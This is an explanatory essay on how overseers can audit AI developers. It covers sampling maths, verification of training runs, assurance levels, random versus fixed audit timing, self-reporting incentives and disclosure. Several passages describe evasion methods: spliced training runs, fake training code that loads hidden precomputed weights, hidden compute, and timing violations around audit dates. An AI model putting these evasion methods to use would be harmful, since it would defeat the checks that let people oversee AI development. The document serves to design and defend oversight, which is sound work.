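An overseer of AI developers can also ask how small a violation matters. Skimping on safety tests across a whole release leaves many false records, and a sample will find one. But a single backdoor, stolen copy of the weights or concealed test result matters, so the overseer needs to check every item that could contain it. That is practical if there are few such items. If a developer ran 1,000 tests, a regulator might name the dozen that the release decision depends on and have the auditor repeat all of them, while sampling the other 988.

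The verifier can also check every segment if a test exists that takes little compute. A dishonest developer might train two models and present the start of one run and the end of the other as a single run. Every segment would reproduce perfectly except at the join, which a random sample would probably miss. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) recommend running low-compute tests on every segment to catch this kind of fraud. With SciCheck, for example, the verifier could compare hashes to confirm that each segment's ending weights match the next segment's starting weights, without re-running anything.

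If neither condition holds, the overseer has to run the full check or accept that it might miss the violation. Jin and colleagues advise customers who can't tolerate any risk to verify every block.

### Random re-running between rival states

Several researchers propose these spot checks for treaties on AI, under which countries such as the United States and China might agree to limit how they train powerful models. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a country declares what its large data centres did, and an inspecting country randomly picks adjacent saved states of a declared training run and repeats the training between them. For a model already in use, the inspecting country regenerates a random sample of the model's answers. Both checks would run on computers both sides trust, so that the inspectors never see the model or the data.

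Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how this could show that a country has not carried out a forbidden training run. Each data centre keeps a register of what its chips did. Inspectors confirm the register by re-running some of the recorded work, then work out whether the remaining chip-hours would have been enough for a violation. Scher and Thiergart call the shared trusted data centre "a tall order", and expect most verification methods to need years of research before use.

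Re-running a segment confirms that the declared program gives the declared result, but not that the program is real training. Baker and colleagues describe a country that submits "training" code which overwrites the model's weights with values prepared in advance and hidden in the data. The inspectors' copy would do the same, so the results would match exactly. Proposed defences include requiring the country to use starting weights and a data order that it could not choose, and testing each saved model for memorisation of the data it was supposedly just trained on. Researchers have tested these defences in only a few experiments, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a new attack may defeat them.

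Re-running a sample of the declared work also cannot reveal work that the country left off the list, so inspectors need an independent measure of how much computing took place. Power consumption is a weak measure on its own. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, used measurements on Nvidia A100 chips to calculate that power readings alone could not rule out hidden computing equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity in the worst case. An operator who deliberately matched the expected energy use could hide at least 41%. When the verifier could re-run the declared work and the operator faced the tightest restrictions they considered, the figure fell to about 6%. Re-running and power readings are much stronger together because the re-run shows how much power the declared work should have drawn.

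The same gap exists inside one country. If a developer gives an auditor 1,000 safety records and withholds the 50 worst, the auditor will find nothing wrong even after checking all 1,000 perfectly.

### When the auditor looks and doesn't notice

The formula for spot checks assumes that an auditor who draws a false item recognises it. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, drop that assumption. In their example, a company has 20 controls, meaning procedures that keep it within the rules, and one is faulty. The auditor inspects eight and has an 80% chance of noticing a fault in a control it inspects. The chance that one audit catches the fault is

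(8 ÷ 20) × 0.8 = 0.32

So an auditor that correctly judges 80% of what it examines can still run an audit with a detection probability of 32%. In the running example, that would raise the audit rate needed for deterrence from 25% to 62.5%.

Three yearly audits, each with a fresh random choice of controls, catch the fault with probability 1 − (1 − 0.32)³ = 0.686. Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that the detection rate within each audit matters more than how often audits happen, and that automated checks are a cheap way to raise it, but their own numbers don't support so general a rule. A single audit has a 32% chance of catching the fault. Perfect inspection of each control would raise that to 40%, inspecting 16 controls instead of eight would raise it to 64%, and holding a second audit would raise it to 54%. Improving detection is the better option when detection is poor to begin with,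 or when improving it is much cheaper than the alternatives.

A more serious problem is that the 0.686 depends on audits being independent, so that an auditor who missed a fault this year would still have an 80% chance of noticing it next year. That's reasonable if the auditor missed it through tiredness or haste. But the 80% could also mean that the auditor's method always finds four kinds of fault out of five and never finds the fifth.

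| Audits | Chance of catching the fault if misses are random | Chance if the method never finds one kind of fault in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 32% |
| 3 | 69% | 63% |
| 10 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | More than 99.9% | 80% |

A single audit gives the same result in both columns, so an overseer can't tell from one year's figures which situation it is in. The results differ once audits are repeated. Repetition makes up for the controls the auditor didn't get to, but it doesn't help with a fault that the method can't detect, because the chance of finding it is zero however many audits are done.

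In most real cases, misses are partly random and partly shared. *The Critical Horizon* (2026), which studies how to place inspections in processes with many stages, gives an upper limit on the value of repeating a test. If repeated results have a correlation of ρ, any number of repeats is worth at most 1/ρ independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand repeats give the auditor no more information than two independent tests.

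SciCheck gives an example of a method that can't find a particular fault. Besides re-running segments, Nguyen and colleagues tried to spot cheating from statistics that the trainer reported at every step. This worked well against some attacks. One detector ranked a run with corrupted training labels as more suspicious than an honest run at least 98% of the time on two of the three networks. The best detector managed only 56% against a trainer who fabricated the end of the run by copying its own earlier statistics, where chance would give 50%. Checking more steps would not have helped, because the copied figures look genuine at every step, and only re-running the work exposed the fraud.

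The precision of a check can matter in the same way. An auditor who recomputes a result on different hardware has to allow for rounding errors. Jin and colleagues found that when a model computes its answers in a common 16-bit number format, these errors are large enough to hide a malicious change, even if the auditor recomputes every block. With 32-bit numbers, the errors are 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and the auditor can detect the change.

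Sometimes the auditor can fix the problem by analysing the same measurements differently. The IAEA normally compares each item it measures with the operator's declared figure and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. An operator can evade this test by falsifying every item slightly. Suppose it overstates each item by one unit, the typical measurement error is two units, and the alarm threshold is six. Each item has less than a 1% chance of triggering the alarm, and the chance that at least one of 100 items triggers it is still below 50%. But averaging over 100 items cuts the typical error to 0.2 units, which makes an average overstatement of one unit easy to detect. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* examines plans that add a pooled test like this to the item-by-item tests, because it is better at detecting small falsifications. For an AI audit, this would mean checking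 whether a developer's reported safety scores are all slightly too good, as well as whether any one of them is badly wrong.

### Many shallow checks or a few deep ones

Suppose an auditor has 100 days to check a release with 100 safety records, ten of which are false. The auditor can spend one day reading a record for inconsistencies or ten days repeating the test it describes. The results depend on how carefully the developer falsified the records.

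| | One-day review | Ten-day repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Records covered in 100 days | 100 | 10 |
| Chance of flagging a carelessly falsified record | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of flagging a carefully falsified record | 5% | 90% |
| Chance of flagging a genuine record | 5% | 1% |

The shallow plan is far better against careless falsification. The auditor reviews every record and will almost certainly flag at least one of the ten false ones, probably about six. If it repeats ten tests instead, it has only a 63% chance of catching any false record, mostly because its sample often contains none.

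Against careful falsification, the shallow plan does no better than picking records at random. The auditor flags about five records, but a false record is no more likely to be among them than a genuine one. The one-day review therefore has a detection rate no higher than its false alarm rate, so under the deterrence condition no fine could deter a careful cheat. The deep plan still has a 63% chance of success.

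False alarms also increase as coverage grows. An auditor who reviews all 100 records from an honest developer will still flag about five of them, and has a 99% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Repeating ten tests produces a false alarm about 10% of the time. The spot-check formula also applies to false alarms. With a false alarm rate of 1% per item, an auditor who draws 29 items accuses an honest developer a quarter of the time, and one who draws 299 does so 95% of the time. Raising the threshold for a flag reduces false alarms but lets more real violations through. Nguyen and colleagues found both errors on their image classifier, where results were hard to reproduce exactly. The tolerance was loose enough to let a partly fabricated segment pass, yet the checks still rejected 4.4% of honest runs.

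The usual solution is to treat a flag from a shallow check as a reason for a deep check, not as a finding. If the auditor spends 50 days reviewing half of the records and the other 50 repeating five tests, starting with the records it has flagged, it catches careless falsification about 95% of the time and careful falsification about 38% of the time. It accuses an honest developer only about 5% of the time. Whether this is better than ten deep checks depends on which kind of falsification the overseer expects. A developer that has read the audit plan and has a lot to gain will probably be careful, which favours putting more of the budget into deep checks and choosing some of them at random, so that a developer can't avoid them by keeping tidy records.

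Nuclear inspectors already combine checks of different depths. The inspection data used in *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* include separate counts of measurements for gross, partial and bias defects, which range from missing items to items that are slightly off.

There is little direct evidence about the best mix of depth and coverage in AI audits. *DepthBenchCAD* (2026) examined the narrow problem of how thoroughly to audit computer-aided design programs written by AI models in order to rate the models. On a fixed budget, deeper audits could make the ratings less reliable because they left room for fewer tasks and fewer attempts at each. No single depth was best in every case, and a method that optimised depth and coverage together did not consistently beat a well-chosen fixed depth. The study didn't involve attempts to fool the auditor, though,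 so its results are relevant to measurement error but provide little evidence about deception, where depth is most valuable.

### What deeper access buys

How deeply auditors can examine a company depends mostly on their access. If they can only send questions to a model, they can't find out how the company trained it, no matter how many questions they send. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how confident auditors can be in their conclusions and how much deception they can rule out. Each level includes the access given at the levels below it.

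| Level | Time | Access added | Rough cost | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | $300,000–600,000 | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the model's internals; samples of training logs; records of computing use; staff across the company | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
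| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; power to examine anything; continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; inspection of chips and buildings; unannounced visits; several independent audit teams | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

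Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as loose estimates with very high uncertainty.

At AAL-1, auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value. They can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and glaring contradictions between a policy and the paperwork. At AAL-2, they gather their own evidence. They repeat a sample of the company's internal evaluations, confirm that the model they tested is the one on sale, and interview staff about how decisions are really made. This can reveal that a company was negligent or reported only its most favourable results. But the auditors are still doing spot checks, so they have to assume that their samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone.

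AAL-3 is meant to uncover most concealment, including secret training runs above an agreed size. AAL-4 should be strong enough for a treaty between countries that expect each other to cheat. Its audit teams share no dependencies, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes, and a second team's audit adds more than repeating the first would.

The levels illustrate why repeating shallow audits doesn't replace a deeper one. Four AAL-1 audits in a year would cost between $1.2 million and $2.4 million, at least as much as the cheapest AAL-2 audit. They would keep up with new releases, but the fourth would be no better than the first at revealing that the company ignores its own safety policy. The running example, in which an audit costs $2 million and exposes skimping 80% of the time, now looks optimistic. That price is in the range for AAL-2, and 80% is plausible at that level for a careless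 developer, but it's probably much too high for one that hides its skimping well.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027, but only if heavy investment began soon.

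Companies have legitimate reasons to resist deeper access. Model weights and training methods are valuable to thieves and competitors, and an auditor who works for several developers could leak one's secrets to another. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on the company's premises or on locked-down devices, or by dividing the sensitive material among team members. Software can also let an auditor run tests on a model without seeing its weights, while keeping the company from seeing the tests. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, though so far only on small systems not in commercial use.

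A company with something to hide could also cite secrecy to refuse the access that would expose it, limiting every audit to the depth least likely to reveal it. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors count any refusal without a good justification against the company, as auditors in other fields do, with a fair process for settling disputes.

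## Fixed dates or random dates

Suppose a developer wants to switch off some expensive safety monitoring for three months while its engineers finish a product. It can switch the monitoring back on afterwards without leaving a trace, so auditors will notice only if they come during those three months. If the overseer audits every December, the developer can switch the monitoring off in the spring without being caught.

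The overseer could instead hold a lottery every month, with a one-in-twelve chance of an audit. That still makes one audit a year on average, but the chance that auditors come at least once during any given three months is now

1 − (11/12)³ = 23%

In the running example, the fine is $100 million and an auditor notices a violation 80% of the time. The developer's expected penalty is about $18 million, which is not quite enough to deter a violation that gains it $20 million. Raising the monthly chance of an audit from 8.3% to just over 9% would make the expected penalty large enough.

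If the overseer holds exactly one audit a year, in a secret month picked at random, a developer that chooses its three months in advance has a 25% chance of an audit during them. But the developer can also wait until the auditors have gone, like von Stengel's inspected party, and run no risk. Three times out of four, the audit happens by the end of September and leaves at least three clear months. The monthly lottery removes this safe period because an audit doesn't make the next one any less likely.

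The drawback of the lottery is an uneven workload. A developer has a 35% chance of no audit in a given year and a 26% chance of two or more. An overseer with six developers would average six audits a year, but in more than a quarter of years it would carry out either fewer than four or more than eight, so it needs a budget it can carry over from year to year.

All of this assumes that the violation leaves no trace. If an auditor could see in December that the monitoring was off in April, the fixed date would work as well as the lottery.

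### When predictable audits are better

In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, Ball and Knoepfle (2023) look for the cheapest inspection schedule that keeps someone working honestly on a long project. In their model, a principal, such as an investor or a regulator, oversees an agent who privately chooses at every moment whether to work or shirk. The agent earns money for as long as the project lasts, and without inspections it would do better by shirking. The project can end with a breakthrough, which can happen only while the agent is working, or a breakdown, which can happen only while it is shirking.

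The principal commits to a schedule of inspections and pays a fixed cost for each. In the simplest version, an inspection reveals any shirking since the project began. If there was any, the principal dismisses the agent, who loses all future earnings.

An agent cares about a future inspection only to the extent that it expects the project to last until then. Suppose that work mainly produces breakthroughs, as it does for an entrepreneur. An agent that shirks delays the breakthrough that would end the project, so it will probably still be there on inspection day. An honest agent may finish earlier and save the principal the cost of inspecting. Fixed intervals are therefore the cheapest schedule, because an inspection date some way off threatens the shirker and often costs the principal nothing.

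Now suppose the agent's work mainly prevents breakdowns, as a bank's risk management does. If the agent shirks, a breakdown will probably happen before a distant inspection does, so only inspections that might come soon deter it. But if the principal inspected only early on, the agent could wait and shirk later. The cheapest schedule is therefore a constant chance of inspection at every moment, no matter how recent the last one was.

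One of Ball and Knoepfle's numerical examples shows the size of the difference. Measure time in years, and suppose that shirking brings on a breakdown at a rate of one a year. Shirking forever would be worth 2 to the agent and working forever 1.25, so without inspections it gains 0.75 by shirking. Failing an inspection costs it the 2. With a fixed gap of τ years between inspections, the agent discounts that loss by e^(−2τ), partly because it values the future less and partly because the project may not survive that long. Shirking doesn't pay as long as

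2e^(−2τ) ≥ 0.75

The principal therefore has to inspect about every six months if inspections come on fixed dates. With random dates, about a 10% chance of inspection each month is enough, or one inspection every ten months on average. The random schedule costs the principal 24% less, after discounting later costs. Fixed dates are cheaper when work mainly produces breakthroughs. In both cases, the right schedule can save far more than in this example.

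The answer changes when inspections sometimes miss shirking. An agent that has just passed an inspection will probably pass another soon afterwards, even if it shirks in between, because little new evidence has built up. A second inspection soon after the first is therefore a waste of money, and a purely random schedule sometimes produces one. If inspections are imprecise enough, fixed intervals are cheapest even for preventing breakdowns.

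If they are fairly precise, the best schedule mixes a fixed date with random ones. Suppose that in the same example a shirker leaves evidence after 2.4 months on average. The principal then does not inspect for the first 4.3 months after a visit. At 4.3 months it inspects with a probability of about 68%, and otherwise it waits for a random date that comes 5.4 months later on average.

Ball and Knoepfle also consider an agent that can erase evidence of shirking by going back to work, like a student who crams before an exam. If the evidence disappears fast enough relative to how fast it builds up, random inspection at a constant rate is again the cheapest schedule.

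| What the work does, and what happens to the evidence | Cheapest timing |
|---|---|
| Mainly produces breakthroughs; evidence lasts | Fixed intervals |
| Mainly prevents breakdowns; evidence lasts and inspections usually find it | Random, after a quiet period |
| Mainly prevents breakdowns; inspections often miss the evidence | Fixed intervals |
| Evidence disappears quickly once the agent behaves | Random, with a constant chance |

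### Which case safety work resembles

Ball and Knoepfle give safety staff who prevent accidents as an example of people to inspect at random. Safety testing and monitoring at an AI developer seem to be the same kind of work. Skimping on this work may also bring the project to a successful end sooner, because it frees engineers and computing power for the race. The model leaves this out because, in it, only honest work produces breakthroughs. Its reasoning still extends to this case, since a developer that expects to win the race by summer has little to fear from an audit scheduled for December.

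Other assumptions fit AI developers less well. In the model, a breakdown is public and ends the project, whereas a real safety failure may go unnoticed, or may harm the public while the company carries on. If skimping rarely ends a developer's project, the developer won't discount a distant audit much more than an honest company would, and this argument for random dates is much weaker. Ball and Knoepfle find that with neither breakthroughs nor breakdowns, fixed intervals are generally best. Their principal can also dismiss the agent, whereas most overseers can only fine a developer or block a release. Finally, the model minimizes only the cost of securing full compliance, so it places no value on finding a dangerous violation early.

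The stronger argument for auditing AI developers on random dates is that developers who know the date can fix violations just before the audit. A company can restore its monitoring, tighten its access controls or move staff back to the safety team within days. But if it released a model without testing it first, it can't fix that afterwards and could only hide it by forging a record. Random dates are therefore most useful for catching violations that can be fixed quickly, and a fixed date may work just as well for the rest. An overseer can also ensure that more violations leave a lasting record by requiring logs that the developer can't alter later.

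### What firms do when they can guess the date

Researchers can rarely observe how a firm behaves between inspections. US nursing homes are an exception because they file daily payroll records. By law, inspectors must visit each home unannounced at least every 15 months, and about once a year on average. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) found that 74% of inspections came between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. Staff at a recently inspected home therefore know that the next routine inspection is probably many months away.

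They built an index of each home's effort from its staffing in 2017–2019 and from care decisions such as how many residents received antipsychotic drugs, which homes sometimes use as a restraint. Effort stayed high for about 20 weeks after an inspection, when inspectors might return to check on repairs. It was lowest in the middle of the cycle and climbed again as the next inspection approached.

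Patients' chances of surviving the next four weeks followed the same pattern. Their health on admission barely changed over the cycle, so a different mix of patients doesn't seem to explain the pattern. Homes in states with shorter inspection cycles also raised their effort sooner, which suggests they were responding to the expected date.

Gandhi and colleagues then used these results to simulate other schedules. They estimate that the threat of inspection currently saves 886 lives a year. Unpredictable timing would save 10% more, or about 89 lives, with the same number of inspections, while strictly regular timing would save 12.9% fewer. Unpredictability helps because a small risk of inspection raises effort considerably, while further risk adds less and less. Spreading the risk evenly over the year therefore produces more effort than concentrating it in a few months. Extra inspections would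 also save 50% more lives under unpredictable timing than they would now, so an overseer that can afford more audits has even more reason to randomise them.

No regulator has tried the random schedule on these homes, so the 10% is a prediction from a model. Random timing also leaves some homes without an inspection for a long time, and the regulator would know 2.7% less about their quality in an average week.

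Restaurants show that firms can prepare for an inspection with much less warning. In a hotel or shopping mall, an inspector often visits several restaurants in one trip, so all but the first have some time to prepare. Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, studied 9,545 inspections in Los Angeles County at sites with more than one food business. When a business received the only inspection at its site that day, inspectors found 7.75% more violations than when they also inspected its neighbours, and 16.3% more of the most serious kind.

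Those figures probably understate the effect, because the Los Angeles records didn't show which business the inspector visited first. Las Vegas records include starting times. *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske 2020) uses them to compare each restaurant with itself, across 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants. When the inspector came to a restaurant first, it received 21% more penalty points and 31% more citations for critical violations than when the inspector came to it later in the visit. The difference was concentrated in violations that staff could fix quickly, which fits the distinction between violations that a firm can tidy up and those that it can't. Likewise, if an overseer audits several AI developers on the same matter, the first audit could warn the rest.

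Predictable inspections can still provide useful information. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) concludes that nursing homes' inspection ratings probably don't reflect their absolute quality, because homes respond strategically, but do predict which homes are better than others. An overseer might likewise use announced audits to rank developers, but using them to decide whether any developer is safe enough would be risky.

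### The air on unmonitored days

Air pollution data can be used to test the effect of making a monitoring schedule public. To save money, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites measure airborne particles only one day in six, and it publishes the dates a year ahead. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around these sites on monitored and unmonitored days. Nothing else obvious changes every sixth day, so a difference between them suggests that the schedule is the cause.

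The satellite detected 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days, on average. The gap did not appear around sites that measured every day, and it disappeared when a monitor that measured one day in six stopped operating. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent pollution was close to the legal limit, but was close to zero when the same county's air had recently been clean.

The pattern suggests that polluters cut back on the monitored days rather than shifting the same pollution to other days. Local governments, which face penalties if their area breaks the limit, may have coordinated some of these cuts. In 346 cities and metropolitan areas, officials were 10% more likely to issue a public air-quality warning, which asks residents to pollute less, on a monitoring day.

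The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) later found that fine-particle pollution rose by about 9% on average when certain sites that measure every third day were offline. But it also rose by about 4% when certain daily sites were offline, so the published calendar can't be the whole explanation. The inspectors suggested that local agencies might be switching monitors off when they expected bad air, but found no proof of misconduct at any particular site.

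The unmeasured pollution could affect legal decisions. Of the sites where the air was worse while they were offline, 18% would have gone from meeting the standard to breaking it if they had measured during the gap. The Office of Inspector General recommended restricting who receives the schedule, and the EPA agreed.

An overseer of AI developers should pay most attention to the result for counties near the limit. A developer has a strong reason to game the audit dates if it is close to the pass mark on its safety tests, and little reason if it passes easily. A predictable schedule may therefore look harmless on average even if it fails for developers near the pass mark.

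### Audits after a release or an incident

An audit can also follow an event instead of a calendar. The overseer might require one whenever a developer releases a model, retrains it substantially or reports a serious incident.

The main reason is that findings go out of date at different speeds. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because models and methods of attacking them change quickly. Findings about access controls and monitoring last longer, and those about governance, such as who can stop a release, last longest. The paper considers annual audits suitable for governance and stable systems, but too infrequent on their own for models. It reports that major releases come about every 110 days. At that rate, a yearly audit done immediately after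 a release describes the latest model for only about 30% of the year.

More frequent audits would help, but they require interviews, documents and follow-up from the same people who work on safety. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend quarterly or half-yearly audits only for the highest-risk areas or after a serious incident. When something unexpected happens, a rapid review could provide limited assurance within six to eight weeks. Eight weeks is quick for an audit but still about half the time between major releases.

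Event-triggered audits give the developer even more control over timing than a fixed calendar does. If a release triggers the audit, the developer sets the audit date by choosing the release date, and it can have everything in order by then. It could also divide a large retraining into several updates, each too small to trigger an audit, or describe an incident as a routine fault. The overseer can reduce these problems by adding up small changes and using triggers that the developer doesn't control, such as a report from a customer or an outside researcher.

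An audit at release is still a good way to check whether a finished model meets a standard. A developer that improves the model before the audit has done what the overseer wanted, provided that it improved more than the test result. But such an audit can't deter the developer from skimping between releases, for example on the security of the model's weights. Audits triggered by events therefore work best alongside random audits throughout the year.

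### How long a finding stays true

An old finding may no longer apply, even when nobody has announced a new model. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested this with a bias audit. Models from different companies read a start-up's pitch and its founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. Within each comparison, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in total.

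Two of the four models in the first audit had been retired a year later, and a third was no longer available through the same service. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available there under the same dated name, and its pattern of preferences had changed. Its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth, and a preference for founders with French names had disappeared. The evidence is stronger for a change in the overall pattern than for any individual change, none of which passed the strictest statistical test. When Facchini repeated the audit five weeks later, GPT-4.1 gave much the same results as in September, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities had clearly grown.

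Every model favoured founders from elite universities in every run, but the bias took a different form in replacement models. DeepSeek's older model funded these founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 percentage points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who relied on the old result would have looked for the bias mainly in the size of the investments, but it now appeared mostly in the decision to invest.

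Old findings can therefore help an auditor decide what to look for, but they are weak evidence that the current model is acceptable. Facchini proposes a new audit whenever a model changes, and a record of the exact version that produced each answer. Customers can't arrange this alone, because the companies promised between zero and six months' notice of changes in their documents, and in both cases Facchini could check, the company gave less notice than it had promised. Rules that accept an audit for a full year, as New York City's does for hiring tools, are better suited to systems that are more stable than these.

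The study concerns bias in investment decisions, and dangerous capabilities may be more or less stable than bias. It also can't show whether OpenAI changed how it ran GPT-4.1 or quietly replaced the model. But an overseer that audits the developer directly can, unlike Facchini, require it to report every change to a model and its safeguards.

Audit findings go out of date, which is also a reason not to rely on a lottery alone. With a one-in-twelve chance each month, there is a 12% chance that two years will pass without an audit. The overseer could set a maximum gap, but a developer would then know roughly the latest date for its next audit. Auditing after each major change as well keeps the findings current without making the random audits predictable.

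### Rewarding developers that report themselves

Some safety failures happen even when a developer does its best, and the developer usually knows about them first. In *Relational Enforcement*, Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) ask how an overseer can get a company both to make an effort and to admit when something has gone wrong. In their model, random shocks can put a company out of compliance, and effort makes compliance after each shock more likely but not certain. The company always knows whether it is complying, while the overseer finds out only through costly inspections.

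Under the best arrangement in their model, the company pays no fines and the overseer inspects it at regular intervals as long as the company reports that it is complying. If the company reports a failure, inspections stop, because there is no point in paying to confirm what it has already admitted. The company then pays a steady fine until it reports that it is back in compliance, and then inspections resume.

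A company that reports a fault early must also pay less than it would expect to pay for hiding it. Suppose that in the running example a developer's monitoring fails in March and takes six months to repair. If the next audit is in December, the developer can quietly fix the fault without paying anything, so it will report only if there is no fine. If the monitoring fails in September instead, the repair won't be finished before the audit. Hiding the failure would then carry an expected penalty of $80 million, so the developer would accept a smaller fine for reporting it.

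With a monthly lottery, the reduction in the fine for reporting a fault could be the same in every month. A developer that hid a fault for six months would face a 34% chance of exposure, and so an expected penalty of $34 million, no matter when it started. A $30 million fine for reporting the fault at once would be less than that in any month. The fine shouldn't be much lower, because a developer that can confess for a small fine has less reason to prevent faults.

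Wagner and Knoepfle nevertheless choose fixed dates, because their overseer can't commit to a plan. If inspections are due on known dates, the company sees at once when the overseer skips one. It then concludes that the overseer has stopped paying attention and stops making an effort. To avoid that, the overseer keeps inspecting. With random dates, nobody can tell a skipped inspection from a month when none was drawn, so an overseer could save money by skipping inspections without losing its reputation. Random dates are cheaper in the model only if the overseer can commit to them.

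They suggest making a lottery credible by having one institution plan inspections and another carry them out, and by publishing inspection records that outsiders can verify. For AI developers, one body could run the draw and another the audits. Without an arrangement like this, a fixed schedule that the overseer keeps may deter more violations than a random one that it quietly abandons.

Self-reporting also fails if companies can choose not to report. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, point out that regulators who tolerate gaps in self-reported data give local governments a reason to skip measurements on high-pollution days. They tested for this by checking whether pollution monitors stop reporting when the government has forecast bad air. An overseer of AI developers could similarly compare gaps in safety logs with the dates of major training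 runs and releases, and treat an unexplained gap as a reason for an audit.

### What surprise visits cost

Visiting each restaurant in a mall on a different day would preserve the surprise, but it would mean more travel and fewer inspections per inspector. Makofske suggests sending a team to inspect several restaurants at once. The EPA originally chose a fixed cycle partly because random monitoring days would have been harder to administer. The nursing-home simulation keeps the number of inspections the same, so random timing would have little drawback for the regulator beyond the slight loss of information.

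AI audits are harder to conduct without warning. Even the lightest of Brundage and colleagues' four levels takes a few weeks to a few months, so a developer could prepare for most of the audit after it had begun. Auditors also need secure access to models and time with key staff, and a surprise visit in the week before a release could pull the safety team away from the work the audit is supposed to protect.

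One solution is to surprise the developer only at the start. On a random date, the auditor orders the developer to preserve its current logs, model versions, access lists and staffing records within an hour. The developer publishes a hash of each file, and the auditor examines the files over the following weeks, at a time that suits both sides. The surprise takes up very little of the staff's time. But the files cover only what the developer records, so auditors would still need to make occasional unannounced visits to check that the records match what people are doing.

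## What to publish about the audit plan

A surprise audit works only if the developer doesn't know the date, but a completely secret plan deters nobody. So the overseer has to decide what to publish about each part of its plan and when to publish it.

Publishing has benefits besides deterrence. Developers have a fair claim to know what standard they must meet, and whether their competitors face the same one. Once a rule is public, legislators and journalists can also check whether the overseer follows it. But a developer can use what it learns to do well in audits without making its systems any safer. This risk is much greater for some parts of the plan than for others.

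| Part of the plan | When to publish it | What a developer could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an audit, and the penalties | In advance | Work out whether a violation pays |
| The dates, releases or records that the lottery picked | Once the developer can no longer change what the auditor will examine | Behave well only where the auditor will look |
| How much evidence a report needs | In advance | Supply the weakest evidence that passes |
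| What the test measures, and the pass mark | In advance | Raise the score without becoming safer |
| The exact test questions | After the overseer has stopped using them | Train the model to answer them |

An overseer can also choose something between secrecy and full publication. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes four levels of disclosure for research evidence: full publication, publication without the dangerous details, access for vetted outsiders only, and delayed release, where the researchers say at once what they are withholding and why. Delayed release suits the draw, and vetted access suits test questions, which a second auditor could inspect. Navaie would also keep a public log of every decision to withhold something, including who made it and a date for reconsidering it. Such a log would make it harder for an overseer to use secrecy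 to hide a weak plan.

### The odds of an audit

In the running example, skimping stops being profitable when the overseer audits 25% of releases. An overseer that audits 26% benefits from publishing its rate, because developers can then see that skimping loses money. If the overseer can afford to audit only 15%, a developer that skimps gains $20 million and expects a penalty of $12 million. Publishing that rate would let every developer see that skimping is profitable. If the rate is secret, some developers will overestimate it and comply.

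That advantage fades as developers count audits. Six developers that each make eight releases a year will make 144 in three years. They would expect about 22 audits at a rate of 15% and 36 at a rate of 25%, so if they share their counts, they can be fairly sure that the rate is too low to deter them. An overseer that keeps its rate secret also gives up the benefits of commitment.

*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses whether an auditor should announce how many tests it will run. In the paper's game, a company has trained a model on people's personal data, and those people have since asked the company to delete it. Removing the data's influence from the model, called machine unlearning, tends to make the model less accurate, so the company would rather not do it thoroughly. The company chooses how thoroughly to unlearn, and the auditor chooses how many tests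 to run and pays for each one. If any test finds that the data still influences the model, the company pays a fine and has to unlearn properly.

Let ε measure how far the model may still differ from one that never saw the data, so that a smaller ε means more thorough unlearning. In the simplest version of the game, an auditor that runs m tests detects the violation with probability

1 − e^(−mε)

If the company can't see how many tests the auditor plans, the auditor can't influence the company's choice, so the auditor adds tests until the next one would cost more than it brings in through fines. With a fine of 20 and a cost of 1 per test, the best number of tests is ln(20ε)/ε. If ε is 0.5, the auditor runs 4.6 tests on average and detects the violation 90% of the time. More careless unlearning is easier to spot, so if ε is 2, the auditor runs only 1.8 tests on average and detects the violation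 97.5% of the time.

Lin and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. Oddly, when fines are high and many people already ask for deletion, additional requests lead the company to unlearn less thoroughly, and the auditor responds by testing less.

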